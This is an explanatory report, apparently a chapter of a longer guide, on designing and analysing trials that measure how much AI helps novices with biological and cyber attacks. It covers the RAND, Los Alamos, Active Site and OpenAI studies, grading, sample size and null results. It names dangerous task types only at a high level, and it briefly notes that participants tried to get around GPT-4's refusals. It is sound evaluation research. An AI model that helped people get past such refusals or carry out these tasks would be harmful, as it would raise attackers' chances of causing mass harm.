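But short studies may also overstate uplift. In the RAND trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions of each challenge, an effect that Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding". If AI mainly gets people started, the control group may catch up given more time. Longer studies also give participants more chances to drop out, share answers or break the rules, and give companies more time to change their models.

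There is also a case against giving participants a lot of help. Someone with a personal coach, custom software and an unrestricted model resembles an attacker backed by a specialist organisation, and most attackers have no such backing. Powerful tools may also do little for people who lack the skill to direct them. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day hacking contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Elite teams with agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as elite teams without them, but less skilled teams benefited much less. This evidence is weak because the contest's organiser supplied the figures and teams were not randomly assigned agents, so the elite teams that used them may have been stronger to begin with. The RAND trial, which did assign AI at random, by contrast found signs of larger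 gains for novices.

Whether a form of help is realistic depends largely on whether it can spread. Once a skilled person has built a scaffold, thousands of unskilled people can use it. Setting up an agent that could run programs by itself once took specialist work, but by 2026 anyone able to install Claude Code had one. It is therefore reasonable to give participants such help even if few attackers have it yet. A personal coach can't be copied, so results that depend on one apply mainly to organised groups, unless AI becomes good enough to coach.

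Organisers who can add a third group can test both claims. One group could use only the internet, a second could use an ordinary chatbot without being trained to use it, and a third could be trained to use the same model with better tools and no refusals. If their success rates were 10, 15 and 30 percent, the uplift would be 5 percentage points for unprepared users and 20 for well-prepared ones. The internet-only group would need equivalent training in planning and research, since those skills could raise success rates without AI.

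## Choosing tasks and scoring the results

Participants can only succeed at the task the organisers set, which in misuse research is nearly always a proxy task. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking two questions of AI safety evaluations, both taken from her graduate-school journal club: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support?

### From answering questions to a complete operation

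Organisers can choose among four levels of task, each closer to a real attack than the one before and usually more expensive to run safely.

| Task | What participants have to do | What the task leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Know or find a fact | Noticing which question matters |
| Writing a plan | Choose the steps and put them in order | Carrying them out and discovering that one doesn't work |
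| Hands-on work | Make a procedure work with real materials | Getting the materials and a workspace, and joining procedures together |
| Complete operation | Do everything in sequence | A real target, the risk of arrest and any route the organisers didn't test |

Test questions are tidier than real laboratory problems. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that benchmarks often use images selected for scientific papers, while everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Test questions also show people what to think about. In *LabBench* (unrelated to the similarly named LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratories up to the point of a decision and had them choose the next step. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When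 given a one-sentence hint, they showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Exam questions often contain that kind of hint.

People who write a plan must make these choices themselves, but they never learn whether the plan works. If the graders miss an error that would ruin an experiment, it doesn't lower the plan's score. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on laboratory trials, argues that text-only evaluations "tend to reward plausible narration", whereas in the lab even a small mismatch with reality can stop the work.

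Results from different levels can differ widely. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues were more than three times as accurate with AI on tasks they did at a computer, but novices with AI in the Active Site trial were no more likely than the control group to complete the core laboratory tasks. The three results also differ in participants, models and time limits, so hands-on work may not explain the whole gap. To isolate the effect of hands-on work, organisers could have the same kind of participants do a written and a laboratory version of one task.

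### The Los Alamos pilot

Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that also does biological research, tried to measure hands-on skill directly. In July 2024, it began working with OpenAI to test how GPT-4o could help with laboratory tasks, according to *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024). *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the small trial that followed. The paper distinguishes knowledge-based uplift, which helps someone describe a procedure, from "real uplift", which helps an untrained person carry it out competently. Much of real uplift is tacit knowledge, which people usually acquire through years of practice.

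Ten employees with no laboratory experience took part. Five were randomly assigned to use the internet and ChatGPT o1, and the other five to use the internet alone. Each participant had two attempts over three days to get harmless bacteria to take up a supplied piece of DNA and produce a particular protein. The laboratory then checked for the protein with an instrument that identifies molecules.

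| Participants who | Internet only | AI plus internet |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed them within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Had the protein confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the AI group's favor on the first attempt about one time in four. The gap also halved after the second attempt. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so the completion rates don't show what novices can do alone. One person in each group completed every day's work and still had no detectable protein, which is a good reason to test the product as well as the steps.

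The observations were more informative than the counts. In early tryouts, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech. Its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve that problem, but participants complained that its long, detailed answers slowed them down. A grader reading the same answers as written plans might have credited their thoroughness.

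Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that a good task should be safe even if it goes wrong, representative of the threat model, and objective to score. It should also have separate segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next, and high "resolution", meaning few or no people can complete it without AI. Their own task fell short on resolution, since most of the control group finished it.

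One suggestion is to make a task harder by limiting time, withholding some materials or mislabelling samples, so that the control group faces a problem that is hard to diagnose without AI. This is risky, since organisers who add obstacles because a chatbot is good at solving them will find uplift that they built into the task. Obstacles should come from the threat model, whether or not AI helps with them. A very hard task can also make the comparison between groups imprecise, as happened in the Active Site trial because so few people in either group completed the core tasks.

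### Why one route says little about the others

A realistic task still covers only one way of doing harm. The core tasks in the Active Site trial represented building a virus from a known genetic sequence, and an attacker might choose something else.

Suppose attackers can take route A or route B, and know which is better. On route A, AI raises the success rate from 2 to 10 percent. On route B, the rate is 12 percent with or without AI. An exercise on route A would measure an uplift of 8 percentage points, but attackers would take route B and do no better than they would without AI. Now suppose AI makes no difference on route A, where 2 percent succeed, but raises the success rate on route B from 1 to 15 percent. An exercise on route A would measure no uplift, although attackers' best chance of success would have risen from 2 to 15 percent.

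Organisers need a reason for choosing which attack route to test. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottlenecks, which are tasks where a little more help could quickly increase the number of successful attacks. In cybersecurity, records of real attacks show which routes criminals use and where they get stuck. Biological attacks are so rare that organisers have to rely mostly on expert judgement.

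Researchers also need evidence that the proxy task resembles the dangerous one in the ways that matter. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing tasks along several dimensions and calculating how similar they are. A proxy would qualify if performance on it predicted performance on similar tasks, with an *R*² above 0.25 on data not used to fit the prediction. *R*² is the share of the variation that the prediction explains, so a proxy could pass even if almost three quarters of the variation were unexplained. Researchers can run this check only on tasks that are safe to perform, so they must still assume that the result extends to the dangerous one.

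### What splitting a workflow leaves out

Dividing an attack into separate tasks makes it safer to study. Hong and colleagues chose tasks whose products didn't belong together, so that someone who completed them all wouldn't have built anything dangerous. They supplied the DNA for virus production, so participants didn't depend on what they had made in the cloning task.

As a result, no participant had to work with a flawed product from an earlier step. Participants also didn't have to acquire materials, since the laboratory came fully equipped. Hong and colleagues warn that their results therefore don't show whether participants could complete a whole project. These omissions probably made success easier for both groups, but they could have either raised or lowered the measured uplift. A chatbot might be very helpful for organising a long project, or useless for persuading a supplier to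 sell.

Organisers can't estimate the success rate of a joined workflow by multiplying the success rates of the separate tasks. In the control group, 55.3 percent succeeded at cell culture, 18.4 percent at cloning and 11.8 percent at virus production. The product of these rates is 1.2 percent, but 6.6 percent of the group completed all three. People who did well on one task tended to do well on others, and nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture. In a joined workflow, errors carried from one step to the next could bring the rate back down.

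### Cyber exercises on isolated networks

Cyber exercises can come much closer to a complete operation, because organisers can build an isolated network and let people attack it without harming anyone. Scoring them also takes less judgement. In a capture-the-flag challenge, organisers hide a piece of text on a computer, and a participant who submits it has almost certainly broken in. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) uses an in-person contest of this kind because it is measurable and ethically controlled but still puts people under realistic time pressure.

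In 2024, Meta ran an early cyber uplift study with 62 of its own staff. Half were novices and half had experience attacking computer systems. Everyone first attempted a challenge with the internet alone, then a different one of similar difficulty with the internet and Meta's Llama 3 405B model. Neither group did significantly better with the model. Because everyone used AI second, practice on the first challenge could have looked like uplift, or fatigue could have hidden real uplift. Having half the participants use AI first would have dealt with this. Vaccaro and colleagues also count the study among those with too little statistical power.

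The newest cyber uplift trial is the RAND study that Aguirre and colleagues ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026 to measure how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Half of the 157 participants could use leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks were three attack chains, or sequences of linked steps, which together covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among more technical participants, but the study's uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant.

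When nearly everyone in both groups fails, as on the harder chains, completion rates can't show whether AI helped, but scores for individual steps can. Pass-or-fail scoring would have hidden the "onboarding" gains novices made on the first questions.

The opposite problem arose within months, when AI agents solved every challenge by themselves. The institute's own tests also show models improving. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 performed in two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps against a company network and one with 7 against an industrial control system. Each generation of models got further than the last with the same amount of computing. Letting a model process ten times as much text improved its performance by up to 59 percent.

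In December 2026, the institute announced that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest simulation, which imitates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research (Digital Journal, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Kovacs (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. Once the best models pass a test, evaluators can no longer use it to tell which of them is more dangerous or how much better the next model is.

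These simulations also lack much of what makes a real attack difficult. Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluators now need active defenders who can detect an intruder and respond. Exercises with defenders are more complex and expensive, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. Defenders may also use AI, so a test without defenders can overstate the advantage AI gives attackers.

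### Rubrics, blinding and agreement between graders

Written plans need graders, who are more consistent when a rubric replaces one overall impression with a list of specific criteria. Each LabBench task has 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the real laboratory decided, and biologists check every task. GPT-6 Astra, the best performer, met 40.8 percent of the criteria on average.

This kind of rubric may give no credit for a different decision that would have worked equally well. The total score can also be misleading, because omitting one essential element ruins a plan, while several minor omissions may not. For misuse exercises, organisers should decide in advance which criteria are essential and report how many plans meet all of them.

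Blinding graders to who used a chatbot is easy when participants hand in physical samples, because a tube of cells looks the same either way. It is harder with written plans, because graders can still recognise a chatbot's style after names are removed. Organisers can test the blinding by asking graders to guess which group wrote each plan. If they guess right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

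Writing style can make AI appear to provide uplift when it provides none. Suppose 10 percent of the plans in each group are workable, and graders recognise 80 percent of those. They also wrongly pass 10 percent of the control group's unworkable plans but 20 percent of the AI group's, because those are written more fluently. The control group then scores 8 + 9 = 17 percent and the AI group scores 8 + 18 = 26 percent, an apparent uplift of 9 percentage points.

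Length has a similar effect when graders give points for each relevant detail. People with a chatbot can paste in a long answer, while people with a search engine may leave out things they know. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, participants with AI tended to write longer answers, and OpenAI noted that it was unclear whether they had found out more or just written more down. A fixed form with a word limit for each answer makes the two groups' work easier to compare. Adjusting scores statistically for length is less safe. If AI helps people think of steps they would have missed, their plans will be longer as a result, and the adjustment will remove some of the real uplift.

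At least two graders should score each plan independently, but the percentage of plans on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose two graders judge 100 plans. Both call 88 unworkable and 2 workable, and they disagree on the other 10, with each calling 5 of those workable. They agree 90 percent of the time. But each calls 93 percent of plans unworkable, so they would agree on 0.93² + 0.07², or about 87 percent, even if they assigned their verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

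κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The graders agreed on 90% of the plans, but chance alone would produce 87% agreement. Corrected for chance, their agreement is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed on only 2 of the 12 plans that at least one grader called workable, and these 12 are the plans that matter most in a misuse exercise.

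Graders can agree and still be wrong, since experts with the same gap in their knowledge will miss the same error. Organisers can check for this by using a safe proxy task and mixing in some plans they already know to be workable or flawed.

### Intermediate milestones

Milestones show progress that a final pass-or-fail score misses, but they can change the apparent result. Hong and colleagues preregistered one milestone for each task in the Active Site trial.

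| Task | Milestone, internet only | Milestone, with AI | Full success, internet only | Full success, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| RNA quantification | 9.2% | 18.2% | 6.6% | 10.4% |

In the cloning task, more people with AI than controls reached the milestone, but fewer finished. Of the 18 controls who reached it, 14 went on to full success, compared with 12 of the 22 people with AI. The numbers are small, and AI may have helped weaker participants reach a milestone they would otherwise have missed.

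Virus production had the reverse pattern, which revealed a flaw in the milestone. Fourteen people with AI succeeded, but only ten reached the milestone meant to show partial progress, so at least four succeeded without reaching it. The milestone measured how many cells had taken up the supplied DNA, while success depended on the amount of virus, for which the team had lowered the pass mark.

Organisers can catch such problems in a small trial run by checking that everyone who succeeds has also passed the milestones. If the claim is about what attackers can accomplish, organisers should treat final success as the main result and use milestones to explain where people got stuck. This works only if each milestone measures what its name suggests.

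### How SecureBio and RAND recoded the cloning task

One badly defined step in the Active Site trial changed how people understood its result. In the cloning task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17, decide how to join them, and assemble them in the laboratory. The first two steps require analysis, which one might expect a chatbot to do well, while the third requires practical skill.

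Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original coding counted 56 of those as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task. It therefore looked as if almost everyone who requested materials had a sound plan and about four in five then failed in the lab, which supported the view that lack of hands-on skill was the main barrier.

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, looked at what participants had requested. Many had asked for several pieces, including the correct ones. Under the original coding, someone who requested the whole bank would have passed. The analysts therefore went through the laboratory notebooks and recorded which pieces each person used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used a wrong combination, including the four the original coding had already marked as wrong. Another four had the right pieces but used an unsuitable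 method.

| People in the AI group who | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | Not coded separately | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the hands-on step | 12 of 56, or 21% | 12 of 29, or 41% |

After the recoding, the same 12 people succeeded, but poor laboratory skills could explain a much smaller share of the failures. At least 31 of the 48 people who requested materials and failed were following an approach that could not have worked. The participants' chat transcripts help explain why: the models often gave wrong advice at this stage and responded badly to poorly written questions. The recoding also weakens an earlier finding that both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, because those rates don't show who knew which pieces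 to use.

The figure of 41 percent may overstate how often novices in general would succeed with a good plan, because the 29 who found a workable approach may have been more careful or more able than the rest. If the other 31 had done equally well with the right plan, about 13 more people would have succeeded, raising the AI group's overall success rate from 16 to 32 percent. If all 31 would have failed at the bench anyway, correct advice would have made no difference. The notebooks can't show which is closer to the truth.

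Coding only the last attempt leaves some uncertainty about why a participant failed. A participant who used the right pieces, failed because of poor technique and then switched to the wrong ones would count as having a planning problem. One who found the right approach only on the final day would count as failing at the hands-on step, although they may only have run out of time.

These figures also don't measure uplift, because they describe only the AI group. People in the control group presumably made planning errors too, so correcting only the AI group's rate would exaggerate the benefit of AI. Even among the 29 with a workable approach, 17 failed, so practical skill and time still seem to have been serious obstacles.

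Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that future trials could find greater uplift because newer models give better advice. This is plausible because a wrong approach stopped about half of those who requested materials. But only a new trial can show whether novices would follow the advice and then complete the laboratory work.

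## Working out how many participants are needed

Even a fair trial of a well-chosen task can be inconclusive if too few people take part. Organisers can estimate how many participants they need before recruiting anyone, based on the success rate they expect without AI, the smallest improvement they think is worth detecting, and the risk of error they will accept.

### False alarms, missed effects and power

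A trial gives a false positive if it finds uplift when AI makes no difference, and a false negative if it misses uplift that exists. The significance threshold, usually 5 percent, sets the false-positive rate. Power is the chance of avoiding a false negative, so a trial with 90 percent power for a given effect misses that effect one time in ten. The usual recommendation in medicine is at least 80 percent power.

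When the outcome is success or failure, the approximate number of participants per group is:

*n* = (*z*α + *z*β)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

As before, *p*₀ is the success rate without AI and *p*₁ is the rate with it. The *z* values come from the normal distribution. *z*α is 1.645 for a one-sided 5 percent test, and *z*β is 1.282 for 90 percent power. The term in square brackets represents the chance variation in the two groups' results. Since the formula divides by the square of the difference, an effect half as large requires roughly four times as many people.

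The formula adds the two *z* values, so swapping the false positive and false negative rates doesn't change the number of participants needed. Researchers usually set the false positive rate lower, for example at 5 percent with a false negative rate of 10 percent. In misuse research, missing a real danger may be the worse mistake, and organisers who think so can swap the two rates without recruiting more people.

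### The Active Site calculation

Hong and colleagues used pilot results to predict that 18.8 percent of the internet-only group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete all three core tasks. They chose a one-sided 5 percent test and 90 percent power. With these figures, (1.645 + 1.282)² is 8.56, the square brackets come to 0.393, and the squared difference is 0.0467:

*n* = 8.56 × 0.393 / 0.0467 ≈ 72 per group

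The team's own calculation gave about 75 per group. It aimed for 160 participants in total to allow for dropouts, and enrolled 153.

The plan failed because far fewer people succeeded than the team had predicted.

| Task | Internet only, predicted | Internet only, observed | With AI, predicted | With AI, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53.0% | 55.3% | 58.0% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
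| Virus production | 42.0% | 11.8% | 63.0% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The predictions for work without AI were nearly right for cell culture but more than three times too high for both cloning and virus production.

Suppose AI really doubles the success rate from the observed 6.6 percent to 13.2 percent. The term in square brackets is now 0.176 and the squared difference is 0.00436, so the trial would need about 350 people per group, or 700 in total.

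After the trial, Hong and colleagues calculated its power using the control group's actual success rate. The trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a rise from 6.6 to about 12 percent), so it would probably have missed a near doubling of the success rate. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17 percent).

Low success rates also make the formula less accurate. The team planned to use a test that relies on the normal distribution, but switched before unblinding to Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. Fisher's test is more conservative, so organisers who expect few successes need somewhat more people than the formula gives.

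### Why baselines are so often wrong

A wrong baseline can leave a trial with too little power even if the organisers guess the effect correctly. Hong and colleagues planned for AI to multiply the success rate by 2.15. If AI had multiplied it by exactly that much from a baseline of 6.6 percent, the trial's power would have been about 46 percent according to the formula, instead of 90 percent.

Baselines are hard to guess in misuse research because often nobody has watched novices attempt the task. Errors also compound when success requires several steps. If the true rate at each of three independent steps is two thirds of the predicted rate, the true overall rate is only 30 percent of the prediction. Asking specialists did not solve the problem. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Detecting that difference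 with 90 percent power takes about 115 people per group, so the trial would have been too small even if the forecasters had been right.

Medicine has the same problem, despite much more experience. *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials* reviews 344 trials and finds that researchers commonly overestimated how many patients would have the outcome under study. Four out of five trials also overestimated the treatment's effect, so a bad baseline is not the only cause of underpowered trials. Tavernier and Giraudeau (2015), in *Sample Size Calculation*, studied the effect of baseline errors alone. They simulated trials planned for 80 percent power, drew 10,000 errors of realistic size in the assumed control-group success rate, and recalculated the power each time. They conclude that such errors can greatly affect power.

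A low baseline can raise or lower the number of participants needed, depending on how the organisers define the effect. The table gives the number of people needed per group for 90 percent power with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

| Success rate without AI | To detect a doubling | To detect a gain of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,526 | 92 |
| 5% | 471 | 150 |
| 10% | 214 | 214 |
| 20% | 86 | 317 |
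| 40% | 21 | 420 |

If organisers expect a baseline of 20 percent and get 5 percent, they need more than five times as many participants as planned to detect a doubling, but fewer than half as many to detect a gain of 10 percentage points. The safest plan is to calculate the number of participants for the whole range of plausible baselines and recruit for the one that requires the most.

Dropouts and contamination raise the number further. In the Active Site trial, 25 of 153 people, or 16 percent, left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures unless they had already succeeded. If the predicted success rates had been correct for people who stayed, and everyone who dropped out had failed, the expected rates would have fallen to 15.8 and 33.9 percent. The trial would then have needed 93 people per group instead of 72. Contamination, where people in the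 control group secretly use AI, shrinks the difference between the groups. The formula divides by the square of that difference, so if 20 percent of the control group uses AI, organisers need roughly 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many participants.

### Counting teams instead of people

The formula assumes that each participant provides an independent result. Members of a team don't, because they share ideas, mistakes and a leader. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which a study of teams needs more people than a study of individuals:

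Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of people per team and *ρ* is the intracluster correlation, which is 0 if teammates' results are no more alike than strangers' and 1 if they are identical. For teams of three with *ρ* = 0.5, the design effect is 2, so the 36 people in the 12 teams of RAND's main comparison would provide as much information as 18 people working alone.

Even 18 is too high for the RAND study, because it assumes that graders scored each team member separately. Each team submitted one joint plan, so the study had 12 observations, which is what the design effect gives when *ρ* is 1.

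Making teams bigger helps little. With *ρ* = 0.5, a team of any size provides less information than two independent people. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* therefore treats the number of groups as more important than their size.

Published correlations come mostly from teaching, and *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most of them between 0 and 0.20. They may be too low for red-team exercises, because members of a red team work on the same plan, whereas students in one class share a teacher but usually take the test alone. Even a weak correlation matters in a large group. A class of 20 with a correlation of 0.05 has a design effect of 1.95, so organisers who train participants in large groups, or seat them in one room where they can copy each other, may need nearly twice as many participants.

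For scores instead of pass-or-fail results, the number of observations per group is:

*n* = 2(*z*α + *z*β)²*σ*² / *d*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of scores within a group, and *d* is the difference to detect. The viability scores that Mouton and colleagues published have a standard deviation of about 0.89 points within the two groups. Detecting a one-point difference with 90 percent power would take about 14 teams per group, and detecting a half-point difference would take about 54 teams per group, or 324 people in total. The actual study, with eight teams in one group and four in the other, would have detected a one-point effect only about half the time.

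### Why small studies exaggerate the effects they find

*Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* explains why an effect detected in a small study isn't necessarily large. Only a large difference can reach statistical significance in a small study, so if the true effect is modest, the study will find it only when chance inflates it. Researchers call this the "winner's curse".

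Suppose AI truly raises success from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, and many teams each run a trial the size of Active Site's. By the same approximation as before, about 39 percent of the trials would find a significant effect. The trials that found one would report an average gain of about 11 percentage points, although the true gain is 6.6.

The exaggeration is worse in smaller studies. In the Los Alamos pilot, which had five people per group, Fisher's one-sided test could have given a significant result only if at least four more people had succeeded with AI than without it, an uplift of at least 80 percentage points.

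Other fields show how large the problem can get. *Dyslexia treatment studies* calculates that reading-programme trials with 20 people per group have 28 percent power under its assumptions, and that their statistically significant results overstate the true effect by a factor of 1.83 on average. In psychiatry, *Statistical power in clinical trials of interventions* finds that underpowered trials reported larger effects than well-powered ones, which is consistent with researchers leaving disappointing results unpublished.

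The bias comes from selecting results by significance. If every team published its estimate, significant or not, the estimates would be too high about as often as too low. In misuse research, selection could also favor small effects. A developer that wants to release a model may prefer to publish a small effect, and a government may classify a large one. Three of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

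Many of these studies are small enough for the winner's curse to matter, meaning that their statistically significant results tend to overstate AI's effect. Their median size was 110 participants. With half using AI and half working without it, a study of that size has 90 percent power on a pass-or-fail task only if AI raises the success rate by a large amount, for example from 10 to 32 percent.

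### Ways to get more from the same participants

Organisers who can't recruit hundreds of people have several ways to get a more precise answer, each of which requires an extra assumption.

**Pilots** can replace a guess about the baseline with data, but only if their participants and conditions resemble those of the main trial. Pilots also have to be large. If two of ten people succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 51 percent. To detect a doubling, organisers would need 86 people per group if the true rate is 20 percent and 385 if it is 6 percent. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or longer trials.

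Organisers can also check the baseline during the trial without finding out which group is doing better. *Early computed tomography coronary angiography in patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome* reports a medical trial designed for an event rate of 20 percent. After 716 patients, the overall rate was 6.8 percent, so the researchers recalculated the sample size from blinded data. The total fell from 2,424 to 1,735 patients even though events were rarer, because the researchers chose to look for a proportionally larger effect and accepted 80 percent power instead of 90. Recalculation can therefore hide the fact that researchers have weakened their original aim. Recalculation also requires recruitment in batches. Active Site's participants all started together, so by the time the low success rate was clear, it was too late to add people who would get the full eight weeks.

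**Easier milestones** raise the baseline success rate. If 20 percent of controls reach a halfway point and only 6.6 percent finish, detecting a doubling at the halfway point takes a quarter as many people as detecting a doubling in completions. Relying on the halfway point assumes that AI helps as much with the rest of the task, which was not the case for cloning in the Active Site trial. An easier outcome also doesn't guarantee enough power. More than half of each group succeeded at cell culture, but detecting a true difference as large as the observed one would take about 215 people per group.

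In a **repeated-measures** design, such as a crossover, each person works both with and without AI. If a person's scores on two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, this needs only a quarter as many people as two separate groups, provided the tasks are equally hard and practice on one doesn't help with the next. The ten non-technical participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues worked this way. But if AI helps some users much more than others, asking the same ten people more questions can't show how much it helps the average novice, because the answers are still evidence about only those ten.

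**Stratification**, or randomly assigning participants within groups of similar people, helps only if the organisers know which characteristics predict success. Active Site grouped people by morning or afternoon session, for logistical reasons. Prior experience with biology or AI did not predict success at cell culture, but scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning did. The odds of success nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in score. The team gave that test at the end of the trial, too late to use the scores for stratification.

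Organisers can also adjust the results for a baseline score. If baseline and final scores have a correlation of *r*, the adjustment reduces the required sample by a fraction of about *r*², which is about half for a correlation of 0.7 but only 9 percent for 0.3. In the example from *Dyslexia treatment studies*, ignoring baseline scores would reduce power from 28 to 13 percent and raise the exaggeration factor from 1.83 to 3.01.

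**Pooling across tasks** combines several imprecise results into one more precise estimate. For the core tasks, Active Site's Bayesian model narrowed the range for the risk ratio from 0.24–2.62 to 0.69–2.35. The new range is about half as wide on a log scale, which would normally take almost four times as many participants. The method assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, which is doubtful for cloning.

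Romero-Severson and colleagues would go further and abandon formal tests in such studies. They argue that people and conditions vary too much, and that organisers learn more by recording in detail how participants use the AI system and where they go wrong. Their pilot supports the second point. But variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them and assign them at random, and a regulator can't learn from a detailed description how often people succeed.

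One rule of thumb for sample size divides 1 by the probability that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that probability is 1 percent, the AI group should have at least 100 people. The reasoning may be that such an attacker would try about 100 times on average, so 100 participants with one attempt each roughly stand in for one persistent attacker. This ignores anything the attacker learns between attempts. Even with 100 participants, a study could easily see no successes if the true success rate is 1 percent.

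### What a larger trial would cost

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to METR. Two well-known biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million respectively. Benchmarks are cheaper to repeat, but METR points out that leading models now beat most of them within months, which makes the yearly costs more comparable.

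At the same cost per person, a trial with 700 participants would cost about $8.7 million. The real figure would probably be lower, because METR describes most of the costs as fixed. Designing the tasks, getting ethical approval and writing the analysis take about as much work for 700 people as for 150, but the costs of laboratory space, materials and pay grow with the number of participants.

METR also says that adding another AI model is straightforward once participants are in place. That is true if everyone in the AI group is allowed to use the new model, but measuring what it contributes by itself would require another group of the same size.

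The trial took four people more than a year of full-time work. METR considers skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation day to day, harder to find than funding. METR suggests that AI companies pool their contributions or that government institutes run the trials, so that a permanent team can reuse what it learns about tasks and baselines.

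## Interpreting results that are not statistically significant

Many uplift trials are too small to detect moderate effects, so they often end with a null result, meaning a difference that is not statistically significant. As with the 20-owner version of the washing-machine trial, a null result doesn't mean that AI made no difference. However, researchers can sometimes show that any effect is too small to matter.

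### Why a high *p*-value does not mean "no difference"

As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, researchers calculate a *p*-value by assuming that AI has no effect, so the *p*-value can't show how likely that assumption is to be true. Halsey reports that about half of scientific papers wrongly present non-significant results as showing no effect.

Two trials with the same *p*-value can support very different conclusions. Suppose 3 of 30 people succeed without AI and 5 of 30 with it in a small trial, while 300 of 3,000 succeed without AI and 318 of 3,000 with it in a large one. The *p*-value is about 0.45 in both. But the 95 percent confidence interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 24 in the small trial, and from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2 in the large one. Because the small trial's interval includes large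 gains, only the large trial gives a regulator grounds for believing that AI adds little.

The mistake matters most when policy depends on the answer. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* criticises an experiment on whether viral infections measurably harm wild salmon. The experimenters had rejected all three hypotheses because the results were not significant, during a dispute over whether one of the viruses threatened salmon populations.

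### OpenAI's 2024 study

The best-known argument about a null result in misuse research concerns OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to use only the internet and half to use the internet and GPT-4, making four groups of 25. OpenAI kept the sample small partly because every additional participant would learn something about biological threats.

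Participants worked alone in supervised five-hour sessions. They answered five written tasks in random order, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. Experts from Gryphon Scientific graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures:

- accuracy, or whether the answer included the key steps
- completeness, or whether it included the details needed to carry them out
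- innovation
- time taken
- how difficult participants found the task

With GPT-4, experts gained 0.88 points on accuracy and 0.82 on completeness, both scored out of 10. Students gained 0.25 and 0.41, respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant. Innovation scores were low in every group, and GPT-4 did not save time. Only two of the 100 participants ran out of time, and the median session lasted just over three hours, so the deadline probably had little effect on these scores.

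The experts may have gained more than the students because of their training or because they used a different version of GPT-4. Their version answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

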